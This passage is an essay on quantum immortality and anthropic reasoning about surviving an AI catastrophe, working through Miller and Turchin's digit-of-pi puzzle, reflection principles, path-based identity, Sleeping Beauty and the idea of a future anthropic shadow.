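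O'Brien also argues that rejecting immortality requires an extra assumption, which is a problem for people like Carroll and Wallace, who want many-worlds to need as little as possible beyond the physics. To say that I might already be the one who is going to die, they would have to hold that there were two people all along, exactly alike until the branches separated, and that I was always one and not the other. David Lewis's theory of identity allows this. But being one rather than the other seems to require some further fact about who I am, beyond anything physical or psychological, and Carroll has dismissed the idea of "some mystical essence". Wallace suspects there may be no fact of the matter.

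Alternatively, they could say that it is irrational to consider only the branches in which one is alive. O'Brien thinks this adds a basic truth about value to a theory that people admire for not needing any. Wallace has derived the Born rule from principles of rational choice, but O'Brien argues that this doesn't help, because the derivation shows how to weigh a given set of possible rewards by their measure, and the dispute is about whether that set should include oblivion.

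Papineau faces a further problem because he also denies that surviving would be evidence for many-worlds. In his view, the survivor learns "I survived", which is no more likely with many branches than with one. Philosophers have used the same argument against explaining the life-friendly constants of physics by many universes, on the grounds that other universes don't make this one any more likely to allow life. O'Brien thinks that either both arguments are sound or neither is, and Papineau, Carroll and Wallace have all shown some sympathy for the multiverse explanation.

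These drawbacks seem real but acceptable. Every theory of rational choice involves a claim about which outcomes count, and "ignore the branches where you are dead" is as much a claim about value as "count them all". O'Brien concedes a good deal here and concludes that if nobody accepts these drawbacks, there may be no fact about which attitude is right.

### A civilisation that keeps surviving

If there is no such fact, O'Brien suggests choosing the attitude that people could live with, and tells a science-fiction story to work out which one that is. In the story, nearly all the world's energy forty years from now comes from a new kind of fusion reactor. Twenty years later, physicists complete their fundamental theory and learn that the reactors should have destroyed everyone long ago by setting off vacuum decay, in which a bubble of space in a lower-energy state expands at the speed of light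 and annihilates whatever it reaches. According to the theory, everyone should expect to die within five minutes, yet the reactors have been running for more than twenty years.

Scientists conclude that many-worlds is true and that humanity has survived only in extremely rare branches. If the average wait for a bubble were five minutes, the measure of those branches after twenty years would be about 10 to the power of −900,000. At first, people who expect to die are terrified. But shutting down the reactors at once would bring famine and war, and nobody can stay terrified for decades in a world that looks like a stable utopia. A new generation grows up expecting to survive, and those who still worry begin to seem like fanatics. O'Brien sees this as a reason to prefer believing in immortality.

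The story is probably right about how the survivors would feel, but it is a poor guide to what anyone should expect beforehand because it includes only the opinions of people in the branches that were spared. O'Brien acknowledges that nearly all the successors of the original population are dead and have no preferences, and that the rest may be biased towards assuming things will stay normal. The reply is that such habits may reveal what people really value. But people also get used to living near volcanoes, so these habits may only show that people adapt to danger.

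The story would be hard to apply to AI in any case. O'Brien chose vacuum decay because it is instantaneous, gives no warning and leaves nobody to grieve, and limits the argument to deaths with no delay after branching. That leaves out the harder cases, where it may be unclear whether the branches have already separated, and most AI catastrophes would be among these.

### Why nobody is a thousand years old

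Another objection is that the people who discuss quantum immortality are all of ordinary ages. If people always go on to experience survival, their lives are endless, and the first eighty years are a vanishingly small part of them. A moment picked at random from such a life would almost certainly come at an immense age, so it would be very unlikely for everyone discussing the idea to be this young.

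The coincidence disappears if moments count in proportion to their measure. Suppose that a person lives for eighty years at full measure, and that the measure then halves every year. The later years add up to

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

so they are worth only two years at full measure, however long they go on. About 98% of the total, 80 parts in 82, falls before the age of eighty. A LessWrong commenter made this point without the arithmetic: there are moments of your life in the remote future, but they are extremely thin, and most of your existence is where you happen to find yourself.

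If measure doesn't matter, the believer's own age is strong evidence against their view. If it does matter, they need to explain why they should ignore measure when they ask whether they will survive the next catastrophe.

Turchin discusses a related argument by the writer Paul Almond, that the chance of being a surviving copy falls as the number of surviving copies falls. Turchin replies that people already know where they are in time, so they are asking what comes next, not guessing which moment of their life this is. That is a fair answer to anyone who treats the present as a random draw, but it doesn't show that survival comes next, and it gives no reason to leave measure out of the answer.

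Turchin also warns that counting measure can lead to absurd results. On his view, if two people differ only in one memory and both forget it, they become the same person, with twice the measure. Forgetting a thousand bits of information would multiply a person's measure by about 10³⁰⁰, enough to offset a thousand events that each had a 50% chance of killing them. Nobody would think that a good reason to lose their memory. But this problem comes from trying to maximise measure and from treating people who become alike as one, and someone can use measure to set their expectations without doing either.

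Tegmark himself now uses measure in this way. He thinks a person is less likely to find themselves in a world where they have less measure, so someone facing the quantum event should expect only the ordinary probability of surviving it.

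## The digit-of-π problem and the likely cause of survival

Even if a pessimist about AI should be certain of surviving, contrary to what Tegmark now thinks, they can still ask whether they will survive because they were lucky or because they were wrong about the danger. The economist James Miller devised a thought experiment that separates these two causes, and he and Turchin posted it on LessWrong in 2024. In the journal version, Turchin and Miller (2025) conclude that anyone who believes AI will probably kill everyone, but expects to survive for anthropic reasons, has to reject or go beyond simple Bayesian reasoning. In that kind of reasoning, people revise a probability according to how likely the evidence was under each possibility.

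In *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, O'Brien calls supporters of many-worlds who expect certain survival "immortalists" and those who keep the ordinary probability of dying "mortalists."

### Two ways to wake up

Someone who doesn't know the tenth digit of π guesses it and goes to sleep. A machine then tosses seven quantum coins. The sleeper wakes up if the guess was right, all seven coins landed heads, or both. Otherwise the machine kills them in their sleep. The guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and the chance of seven heads is 1 in 128.

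The digit is the same in every branch, but the coin results vary between branches. The sleeper wakes in every branch if the guess is right, but only in branches with 1/128 of the total measure if it is wrong.

In the AI version, a right guess corresponds to the "doomers", people with a very high P(doom), being wrong about the danger. Miller and Turchin give this a 10% chance. Seven heads corresponds to the doomers being right and humanity getting extremely lucky. P(doom) is then 0.9 × 127/128, or about 89%.

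Let *p* be the chance that the guess is right and *q* the chance of seven heads. The sleeper can survive with a right guess, or with a wrong guess and lucky coins, so

P(survive) = p + (1 − p)q = 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/128 ≈ 10.7%

(One commenter on the post multiplied 1/10 by 1/128 and got 0.00078. That is the chance of a right guess and seven heads together, but either is enough.) A survivor should therefore think

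P(guess right | survive) = p / (p + (1 − p)q) = 0.1 / 0.107 ≈ 93.4%

Counting people gives the same answer. Suppose that 128 groups of ten people take part, and that the people in each group all guess different digits. One person in each group must be right, so 128 people guess right and survive. The other 1,152 each have a 1 in 128 chance of surviving, so on average 9 of them do. That makes about 137 survivors, of whom 128, or 93.4%, guessed right.

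Turchin made a similar count in the comments but compared 1/10 with 10/128, which makes the two causes look almost equally likely. The first figure is one person's chance of surviving by guessing right, while the second is roughly how many lucky survivors to expect in a group of ten. For the whole group, the figures to compare are 1 and 9/128.

Survival multiplies the odds that the guess was right by 128, from 1:9 to 128:9. How much this changes the survivor's opinion depends on how confident they were in the guess beforehand.

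| Chance beforehand that the guess is right (the doomers are wrong) | Chance of surviving | Chance, given survival, that the guess was right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.4% | 99.2% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 93.4% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 11% |

Even a pessimist who was 99% sure of the danger should, on finding themselves alive, think it slightly more likely that they were wrong than that they were lucky. Luck is more likely only if they began with less than a 1 in 129 chance of being wrong. These results depend as much on the chance of surviving a real danger by luck as on the pessimist's initial confidence, and 1 in 128 is only an illustration. If war, politics and chance discoveries gave humanity a 1 in 10 chance of escaping a real danger, a survivor who began with a 10% chance of being wrong would end up at only 53%.

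### Why the numbers conflict

So far none of this requires the many-worlds interpretation. A mortalist goes to bed 10% confident in the guess. If they wake up, they become 93.4% confident, because they were unlikely to wake up unless the guess was right.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, describes the rule that keeps such changes honest. A person's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs that the evidence might lead them to, weighted by how likely each piece of evidence is. For a hypothesis H and a possible observation E,

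P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 attacked the reasoning that convicted them. Under that reasoning, a wicked life proved the accused guilty, and so did a good one, because witches pretend to be virtuous. But if either discovery would make a judge more suspicious, the judge should already have been more suspicious before learning which kind of life she had led.

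For the mortalist, the sum balances. Everyone who dies guessed wrong, so the second term is zero:

0.107 × 0.934 + 0.893 × 0 = 0.10

The immortalist has set P(E), the chance of waking up, to 1. The second term disappears and the rule becomes P(H) = P(H | E). Someone certain to wake up can't learn anything from waking up. They can be 10% or 93.4% confident in the guess, but waking up can't move them from one to the other.

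The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended a closely related rule called reflection, which says that a present opinion must lie within the range of opinions one might come to hold later. His *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995) gives the example of a weather forecaster who, at six in the evening, announces a 50% chance of rain. The forecaster's own procedures guarantee that the eight o'clock forecast will be below 20%, whatever data come in overnight, so the evening forecast is plainly flawed. An immortalist who says 10% tonight and expects to say 93.4% in the morning makes the same mistake.

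The mistake would cost them money. Suppose that in the evening the sleeper sells a friend a 10-cent ticket that pays a dollar if the guess is right. If the sleeper wakes up, they buy the ticket back for 93.4 cents before anyone looks up the digit. Each price is fair by the sleeper's beliefs at the time. The immortalist is certain of waking up, so they should expect to lose 83.4 cents. The mortalist has a 10.7% chance of losing 83.4 cents, but otherwise dies with a wrong guess, and their heirs keep the 10 cents. The expected loss and gain are both 8.9 cents, so they cancel out.

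A post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, *Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization* (2013), gives a version of the argument that doesn't involve money. If a person knows that their later confidence will be 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, it is irrational for their confidence to be 0.5 now, because 0.3 would be closer to all three. An immortalist whose confidence is 10% could likewise get closer to 93.4% by moving to almost any higher number.

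### Exceptions to reflection

Reflection has well-known exceptions, and it matters whether this is one of them. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) discusses a drug that makes people almost certain they can fly by flapping their arms. Knowing that you will take it tonight is no reason to believe now that you can fly. Another example is someone eating spaghetti who knows they will later forget the meal. They will then think there is only a 10% chance that it was spaghetti, since that is how often they eat it, but they shouldn't doubt now that they are eating spaghetti.

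Briggs proposes that people should follow reflection only if they are certain that they will respond properly to true evidence. The sleeper seems to meet this condition, because they wake up with their memory and judgement intact, and the evidence "I am alive" is true.

Read literally, van Fraassen's rule compares a person's present belief with the beliefs they might hold later, but the dead hold none. The only later belief a mortalist might have is therefore also 93.4%, yet they have a good reason to stay at 10% tonight. A friend who checks on them in the morning will be 93.4% sure of the guess if the sleeper is alive and certain it was wrong if the sleeper is dead. Weighted by their probabilities, those two beliefs average to 10%. The friend's possible beliefs cover the case where the sleeper dies, which the sleeper's own leave out. An immortalist can't use this excuse, because they deny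 that their own later beliefs leave out any case.

Mathematics may be another exception. Spohn (2023) restricts a forward-looking reflection principle to empirical matters because he thinks beliefs about formal matters need a different theory. Digits of π are formal, but nothing important changes if the sleeper instead has to guess a digit that someone sealed in an envelope last year. That digit is now the same in every branch the sleeper could reach, and none of the numbers change. The difficulty of alignment also isn't purely mathematical.

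A commenter on the LessWrong post *Conservation of Expected Evidence and Random Sampling* called the conservation rule a trivial theorem that always holds once you specify what the probabilities are about. If so, the immortalist must be relying on O'Brien's two meanings of "What should I expect?", one for the 10% and the other for the 100%, rather than on a counterexample to the rule. But working out the likely cause of survival requires using both numbers in one calculation, so the immortalist has to decide how to combine them.

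### Giving up the probabilities

Miller and Turchin's first proposed solution is either to give up on estimating probabilities or to ignore quantum immortality. These options are very different. Someone who ignores immortality can keep every probability in the example, because 10%, 10.7% and 93.4% are consistent with each other.

Turchin argued in the comments that rejecting immortality requires a finite universe without branches, a soul that copies lack, or a decision theory designed to avoid the problem, which would make the argument circular. But mortalists such as Carroll, Papineau and Wallace accept branches without appealing to a soul, and their view removes the paradox.

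Continuing to believe in immortality while refusing to give odds is harder to defend. Miller and Turchin note that it would leave a person unable to plan investments or protect their reputation. Refusing to give odds also means that a survivor who is about to look up the digit has no opinion on whether they guessed right. That would be strange, because they know that in a large experiment 128 out of every 137 people in their position will find that they did.

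### Accepting 93.4% before going to sleep

The second way out is to "bite the Bayesian bullet". If I will certainly survive, and survivors have mostly guessed right, then I should be 93.4% confident in my guess tonight. This satisfies reflection, because my belief is the same before and after. But it also makes me seem able to predict digits of π.

They can test that power before going to bed. If 1,280 people accept the argument and look up the digit straight away, only 128 will be right. Anyone who paid 93 cents for a dollar ticket on their own guess would get back 10 cents on average. The sleeper would also have been just as confident in any other digit, since the argument doesn't depend on which one they chose. Using twenty coins instead of seven would raise their confidence above 99.999%, although untossed coins are no evidence about π.

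A commenter defended this kind of reasoning with a genie. If you ask the genie whether you will become immortal, and it says yes and disappears, you should raise the probability of whatever would help you live that long. The commenter thought that believing in quantum immortality should have the same effect. If a reliable genie told the sleeper that they would wake up, the sleeper would be justified in being 93.4% confident that they had guessed right. The genie's answer is informative because it would say yes to everyone who guessed right but to only 1 in 128 of the others, so most people who asked would be told no. Quantum immortality implies that all ten people who guess ten different digits will wake up, so it can't help any of them work out whether they guessed right.

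If we accept the 93.4% figure for AI, then the deadlier a hostile AI would be, the more confident we should be that AI is safe. Suppose a pessimist with a 10% chance of being wrong learns that the odds of escaping a hostile AI by luck are one in a million, not 1 in 128. On this reasoning, their confidence that AI is safe should rise from 93.4% to over 99.999%.

Someone who accepts this way out also no longer holds the combination of beliefs it was meant to save, because they have argued themselves out of thinking that AI will probably kill everyone, without learning anything about AI.

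Miller and Turchin call this way out unsatisfying, though they note that predicting the future is a familiar feature of reasoning as if one were a random member of a group of observers. The Doomsday argument, for example, uses a person's place in the order of human births to predict how long humanity will last. The comparison will reassure only people who already accept the Doomsday argument.

### Following the path instead of pooling the survivors

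The remaining way out depends on what makes a future person me. On the state-based view of identity, any future mind similar enough to mine is me, however it came about, while on the path-based view only minds continuous with my present one are.

Copying shows how looking only at the final states and following the paths to them can lead to different probabilities. If a machine makes ten copies of me at once, I might give each a 1 in 10 chance of being the one I become. If it instead makes them one after another, each from the one before, I have an even chance at every step of staying where I am or going on as the new copy, so my chance of ending up as the tenth is only 1 in 1,024. The same ten copies exist in both cases, so someone who looks only at the final states will treat the cases alike.

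Turchin devised a path-based reply to Miller's puzzle:

1. My guess is probably wrong, with a chance of 90%.
2. If it is wrong, only seven heads can save me.
3. I am certain to survive, so if the guess is wrong, the coins will save me.
4. So there is a 90% chance that I will owe my life to the coins.

Whenever the guess is wrong, immortality raises the low chance of seven heads to 1, so the sleeper learns nothing about π by waking up. Their confidence is 10% before and after sleeping, which satisfies reflection and conservation of expected evidence. In the AI version, the pessimist stays a pessimist and expects to survive by luck. This is the only one of the three solutions that preserves both a high P(doom) and certain survival.

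| View | Chance of waking up | Guess right, believed tonight | Guess right, believed on waking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortalist | 10.7% | 10% | 93.4% |
| Immortalist who pools all survivors (state-based) | 100% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Immortalist who follows each path (path-based) | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| The inconsistent combination | 100% | 10% | 93.4% |

The 10% in the path-based row depends on more than a theory of identity, because a mortalist can also think that only continuous minds count as them and still be 93.4% confident on waking that they guessed right. The path-based immortalist gets 10% by treating a right guess and a wrong one as separate cases and discarding the branches in which they die from each, so that survival has a probability of 1 in both. The state-based immortalist discards those branches only once, after putting the survivors from both cases together.

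The path-based answer also depends on where the path divides. One commenter favoured path-based identity but thought it didn't support step 3. In their view, coins are no more likely to land heads because somebody would otherwise die. Once the coins have landed, the sleeper is already on a path, and on most paths at least one coin shows tails. Immortality can take effect only at the moment of death, by making the machine fail to kill them. On this account, there is a 10% chance that the sleeper survives because the guess is right, a 0.7% chance that the guess is wrong and the coins save them, and an 89.3% chance that they survive because the machine fails. The commenter added that the sleeper might then face repeated attempts, and perhaps be trapped in endless torture.

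Turchin answered that seven heads has a measure of 1/128, far higher than that of a machine failure, so it is the more likely way to survive. He is right if the sleeper's path runs directly from falling asleep to waking up, because the coin tosses and the killing are then a single step, but the commenter is right if each physical event is a separate step. The sleeper experiences nothing in between that could show which description is correct. The commenter's version fits AI better, because people could live for years after the safe and doomed branches had separated. The path-based pessimist should then expect to survive mostly because of last-minute malfunctions.

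### A bet among the survivors

A bet can test path-based beliefs after the sleepers wake up. Before anyone looks up the digit, each survivor can buy a ticket that pays a dollar if their guess was wrong. Path-based immortalists think there is a 90% chance that it was, so they should be willing to pay up to 90 cents.

If all 1,280 sleepers are path-based immortalists, the 137 survivors pay $123.30 in total for their tickets. Nine of them guessed wrong, so the tickets return $9, and the survivors lose an average of 83 cents each. Survivors who believed the 93.4% figure would have paid no more than 6.6 cents a ticket, and as a group they would have broken even.

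A path-based immortalist can object that the other sleepers are different people. My own guess is either right in all my branches or wrong in all of them. If it is wrong, every surviving version of me gains 10 cents, and if it is right, every surviving version loses 90. With a 90% chance of the first and a 10% chance of the second, the bet is fair:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0

This treats my survival in 1/128 of the measure as just as important as survival in all of it. If gains count in proportion to measure, the gain shrinks to 0.9 × 10/128, or about 0.07 cents, and the ticket loses nearly 9 cents on average.

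So the right price depends on what the bettor is trying to maximise. In *Anthropic Decision Theory*, Armstrong argues that many such puzzles have definite answers once the decision is fully specified. A bettor who cares about the total winnings of all their surviving selves, weighted by measure, should refuse to pay 90 cents, while one who cares only about how the typical survivor does in each possible case can accept.

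The path-based account of the next morning, when the survivors meet at breakfast, is still hard to believe. Each survivor was certain of waking up but not certain that the others would, so each thinks that every other survivor probably guessed right and that their own guess was probably wrong. Yet they all have the same kind of evidence, and 128 of the 137 will soon learn that their own guess was right. Turchin concedes that quantum immortality makes sense from a first-person perspective but not from a third-person one.

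The objection that the others are different people also fails if the sleeper picks the digit with a ten-sided quantum die, because all ten guessers are then the same person's future selves. Before rolling, the path-based immortalist gives each digit a 10% chance because each has a tenth of the measure. They therefore expect to wake up having guessed wrong, although they guessed right in 93.4% of the measure in which they wake up. They use measure to divide their expectation between the digits but ignore it when the coins fall, whereas a mortalist uses it at both stages.

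Miller and Turchin point out that the AI case differs from the guessing game. In the game, different people can guess different digits, so somebody in a large universe always wins. But alignment is either easy for every civilisation or hard for every civilisation, so no survivors of AI could compare themselves with others for whom its difficulty was different.

Miller and Turchin compare this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which God tosses a coin and creates one person if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, and nothing else exists. One answer is that a person learns nothing about the coin from existing, so the chance of tails stays at one half. The other is that a person is more likely to exist if there are more people, so the chance of tails is 1,000/1,001. Miller and Turchin think that expecting AI to be safe because of quantum immortality resembles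 the second answer.

The two cases also differ in what people know. Until morning, the sleeper who guessed right is exactly like the one who guessed wrong, but people in a world where alignment is easy might know different things because their history of AI research might be different. Miller and Turchin reply that someone could still count as the same person if the news about AI isn't central to who they are, although this might not be true of a scientist who has spent a lifetime on neural networks. That reply works only with the looser, state-based idea of identity, because no path leads from a world where alignment is hard to one where it is easy.

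### How commenters defended path-based identity

The commenter who raised the failed killing thought it was reasonable to let a person's history affect their probabilities, because people do the same with ordinary objects. Suppose one bag holds a red ball and another holds a thousand blue balls, and a fair coin decides which bag I get a ball from. My chance of getting the red ball is one half, and each blue ball is much less likely, because the coin is fair however many balls each bag holds.

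That is a good argument against treating oneself as a random pick from all similar minds, but it doesn't help immortalists. Suppose someone draws from a first bag one time in ten and from a second bag the rest of the time, and destroys 127 out of every 128 balls from the second bag before anyone sees them. A person who receives a ball should be 93.4% sure that it came from the first bag. Before the draw, though, they should expect that they will probably receive nothing. Applying the same reasoning to people gives the mortalist's answer to the π problem.

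The commenter's other reason was that path-based identity blocks tricks for changing one's own probabilities by making copies of oneself. Yudkowsky described the best-known trick in *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009). A person who exists as a computer program buys a ticket in a quantum lottery with odds of a billion to one, then suspends themselves until the draw. If they win, their computer makes a trillion copies of them, wakes the copies for ten seconds to experience winning, and merges them back into one. If they lose, they wake up without being copied.

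If every copy counts equally, the trillion winners outweigh the billion-to-one odds against winning by a thousand to one, so the person should expect to see a winning ticket when they wake up. After the merger only one winner remains, who won't notice that anything has changed.

Yudkowsky found no response he was comfortable with. One was to accept that people can steer their own experience by making copies of themselves, which he called having "anthropic psychic powers". Another, suggested by Bostrom, was to expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. But a person who has won after five seconds will almost certainly still have won after fifteen, so someone who is 99.9% sure of having won at five seconds must be about as sure of having won at fifteen. Bostrom's suggestion therefore breaks the same averaging rule as believing 10% tonight and 93.4% tomorrow.

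One could also deny that there is any sense in which I will be myself in five seconds rather than Britney Spears, to use Yudkowsky's example. He doubted that a selfish person who believed this could calmly jump off a cliff, expecting somebody else to hit the ground. A fourth response is that identical copies don't add weight to an experience. He thought this might not help, since the trillion copies could each see a slightly different scene and forget the difference before merging.

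He also noticed that quantum branching doesn't allow the trick. If a winner splits into a trillion branches, the branches share the winner's original measure, and merging them gives the same total, so the odds stay at a billion to one throughout. This no longer holds when immortalists discard the branches in which they die, a step Papineau calls premature renormalisation.

Path-based identity avoids the lottery trick for a similar reason. Only one path in a billion leads to the winning ticket, and making copies at the end of it only divides that path further. Turchin agreed, but thought he could nearly recreate the trick with a different machine. A sleeper starts in a red room. The machine makes a copy in a green room, so the sleeper has an even chance of being the original or the copy. It then copies the copy, which gives the sleeper a quarter chance of being each of those two. It then merges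 one of them with the original in the red room. Two people wake up, one in each room, but the sleeper had a three-quarters chance of waking up in the red one. If the person in the red room wins $100 and the person in the green room loses $100, the sleeper should expect to gain $50.

The commenter objected that merging that copy with the original is no different from moving it to another red room, and that the chance of seeing red naturally goes up when more of the sleeper's possible futures are in red rooms. They added that nobody could use this to win a lottery, because people can't move between branches.

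Turchin's deeper worry was that an outsider who knew everything about the two rooms' state afterwards still couldn't work out that the sleeper's chances had been three to one. The difference would be a hidden variable in the person's past. He thought this conflicted with the view that a mind is just the computation it carries out, and would require something that travels along the path, such as a soul. The commenter replied that the past is as physical as the present, so a being who knew the whole history of the world would know the variable too. Turchin himself noted that the art world also identifies paintings by their history of ownership.

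The commenter's argument seems stronger. Two coins lying heads up can look identical even if one came from a fair toss and the other from a rigged one, and explaining the difference in their chances doesn't require a soul. This makes path-based identity a reasonable view, but it doesn't show that survival is certain on every path.

Yudkowsky gave a different reason for caution in a comment on *The Anthropic Trilemma*. He imagined deciding that only future selves who won the lottery would count as him, then waking up to find losing numbers and wondering what had gone wrong. Immortalists can usually say that in the branches they leave out, nobody wakes up to be disappointed. But somebody does in the π problem, where most path-based survivors will look up the digit and be surprised that they guessed right.

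Another LessWrong contributor, Wei Dai, had been working since 1997 on how to assign probabilities when people can be copied, and eventually decided to do without such probabilities. In his view, an agent who can copy and merge itself should choose actions by their consequences and never ask what it will experience next. This is a more principled way of giving up the probabilities than refusing to estimate them, but he saw a problem. If you are going to be tortured in an hour, should you make many copies of yourself who won't be tortured, so that you have less reason to expect torture? Much of what people want depends on what they expect to experience, and Dai found no obvious way to translate those wishes into a theory without such expectations.

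### Sleeping Beauty

Miller and Turchin also connect their puzzle to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes up, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" say one half, because the coin is fair and she always knew she would wake up. "Thirders" say one third, because there are three possible awakenings and only one follows heads.

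Miller and Turchin suggest that halfers follow the path, in which the coin first divides the possibilities in two and the day then divides the tails half again. Thirders treat all three awakenings as alternatives at the same level. Like the sleeper in the π problem, thirders know in advance what they will believe. Beauty gives heads a probability of one half on Sunday, knowing that she will give it one third on Monday. But the experiment leaves her unable to tell which day it is, and loss of memory is a recognised exception to reflection. The sleeper, however, remembers everything and knows when they have woken up.

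The commenter who defended path-based identity thought the comparison with copying was a mistake. If the coin lands tails, Beauty wakes up on both days. In Turchin's machine, before any merging, a sleeper who ends up in a green room is only one of the two people there. If the experimenters remove an arm from one of those two, the sleeper has a 25% chance of losing an arm. If they remove Beauty's arm before the Tuesday awakening, her chance is 50%, because she always reaches Tuesday if the coin lands tails. Reasoning that works for copies therefore may not work for one person who wakes up twice.

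Turchin also proposed a third position, the "two-thirder" view. Beauty raises her confidence in tails to two thirds because tails leads to more awakenings, and she keeps it there even after she learns that it is Monday. This would favour histories with longer futures, so it could support the third option in the original post, that events which will help a person survive may already be visible. The commenter called the two-thirder view "the worst of both worlds". The experimenters don't need the coin until Monday night, so they could toss it after telling Beauty what day it is. She would then pay up to 67 cents for a dollar ticket on tails before the toss of a fair coin, and at that price she would lose about 17 cents on average.

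## Whether future survival leaves signs in the present

If someone is sure to survive AI, whatever will save them may already have begun. Miller and Turchin call this possibility "future anthropic shadow" and take it seriously because they find the other answers to the π problem so unsatisfactory. A person who believed in it would search the news for wars, shortages and anything else that might hold AI back, and treat them as early signs of their own survival. The name comes from "anthropic shadow", an older idea about past disasters that gives people a reason to worry more.

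### Disasters that leave nobody to count them

Observers exist only where no disaster has wiped them out, so their history may contain fewer disasters than the real danger would suggest. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out how large the error could be for a single event, such as the eruption of a supervolcano. Let P be the chance that the eruption happens in a given period, and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Among survivors, the share with an eruption in their past is

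PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose the chance of an eruption (P) is 0.5, the chance of surviving one (Q) is 0.1, and there are 100 planets like Earth. Fifty have no eruption. The other 50 have one, and people survive on five of them. That leaves 55 inhabited planets, of which five have had an eruption, so inhabitants who pooled their records would put the risk at 5/55, or 9%. The true figure is 50%, which is 5.5 times as high. The error grows as the event gets deadlier. If nobody can survive an eruption, no inhabited planet has a record of one, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the lack of such a record should give people no confidence that they are safe.

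They apply this to supervolcanoes, asteroid and comet impacts, exploding stars and extreme solar flares, because estimates of how often these happen depend largely on traces found on Earth. If a 100-kilometre asteroid had struck in the last million years, nobody would be here to find its crater. Counting the asteroids that now pass near Earth avoids this problem. The Moon's craters would help too, but scientists can't yet date enough of them precisely.

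Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that survivors don't need to correct for the bias in the record of past eruptions, because their long survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and this evidence cancels out the bias.

Suppose half of all planets are dangerous, with a one in two chance of an eruption in each period, and the rest are calm, with a one in eleven chance. As before, people survive one eruption in ten. On one planet, people have lasted 22 periods and found traces of two eruptions. Survivors on a dangerous planet typically have such a record, and are about 15 times as likely to have it as survivors on a calm one. But people are about 79,000 times as likely to survive 22 periods on a calm planet. Combined, these two ratios favour a calm planet by about 5,000 to 1, so the survivors should believe that the true eruption rate is close to the one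 they see.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's record and whose existence never depended on the Earth's eruptions. The Martian and the Earthling know the same facts, so they should reach the same estimate. This assumes that being the Earthling and not the Martian gives a person no more information about volcanoes, which seems right. Some theories of anthropic reasoning also treat a person's existence as evidence about how many people there are. Thomas thinks people shouldn't have to wait for philosophers to settle that question before making ordinary estimates of chance. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, a LessWrong post, argues that even the self-sampling assumption, on which people reason as if they were randomly chosen from all observers, doesn't support the shadow.

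### Obstacles to AI as good omens

The future version began with the writer Gwern's suggestion that a war in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would cause a hardware shortage and pause AI development everywhere. Gwern also suggested that American sanctions on China's AI technology made such a war more likely. Other people gave this an anthropic reading. One wrote on Twitter that if AI needed a lot of computing power to cause extinction, you would be more likely to find yourself in a world where computing power was hard to get because cryptocurrency miners bought up the graphics chips, a pandemic disrupted supplies, and the United States and China fought over Taiwan.

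Miller and Turchin point out that this differs from what Bostrom and his colleagues meant by an anthropic shadow. The original shadow hides past dangers from survivors. In the new version, the fact that people will survive a future danger changes what they should expect to see before it.

*Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, a post on LessWrong, applies the idea to world events in general. It argues that if AI is coming soon and the shadow is real, we should expect "increasingly weird and unlikely events" and a break in the long trend towards a more stable and peaceful world. However, somebody could probably have described almost any decade in those terms.

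The Taiwan example has its own problems. Miller and Turchin noted in 2024 that Nvidia seemed likely to make three million of its H100 AI chips that year, so there was little sign of a shortage, though they thought the risk of war remained high. A war also might not stop AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, which doesn't rely on anthropic reasoning, predicts that the United States would probably lose access to Taiwan's chips during the fighting. It would still have the Arizona factory of TSMC, Taiwan's main chipmaker, and China's own factories would probably suffer less. Somebody in Embee's thread asked whether people should move to New Zealand in case of nuclear war. Turchin replied that it was a good place, but not everyone could move there or guess the right moment to go.

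### Lucky events and universal facts

In the same thread Turchin separated a weak form of the claim from a strong one. The weak form is that a person who will survive is more likely to be in a world where some event, such as a Taiwan war, prevents dangerous AI, and that they may already see signs of it. Whether such an event happens can differ between branches. The strong form is that such a person is more likely to be in a world where alignment is easy in theory, which would be true in every branch.

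A participant accepted something like the weak form but objected to the strong one. In the participant's view, if we survive, a nuclear war or some other collapse will probably have happened. Mathematicians might have kept working on alignment without computers while civilisation recovered, and had solutions ready by the time anyone could build AI again. But we can't infer on anthropic grounds that alignment was easy, because its difficulty is a logical fact that doesn't depend on whether anyone survives. The participant allowed one exception, because whether researchers stumble on a kind of AI that is easy to align does depend on history.

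The objection is right that selection between branches cannot cause a change in something all the branches share. But survivors can still treat their survival as evidence that alignment was easy, and in the π problem a survivor should be 93.4% sure of having guessed the digit correctly. The strong form is wrong to use that evidence before anyone has it.

Miller and Turchin call the signs expected under the strong form a "logical anthropic shadow". People might notice that each improvement in AI costs more than the last, or that some alignment method works better than anyone expected. If alignment is easy, survival doesn't require luck, such as a war that happens to interrupt AI development, but both kinds of sign could appear together if the danger is small but not zero. The idea therefore fits very different events, since a believer can see a chip shortage as luck and a successful alignment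 experiment as proof that there was never much danger.

Miller and Turchin's comparison with Bostrom's coin-tossing God applies only to the strong form, which resembles the view that a person's own existence makes it almost certain that God created a thousand people rather than one. The weak form concerns only the luck of one timeline, not the whole universe.

When Bostrom's people ask about the coin, all thousand of them may already exist. In the AI case, however, about eight billion people are alive today whether alignment is easy or hard, so counting them favours neither possibility. The strong form has to count the people, or the moments of experience, that are still to come.

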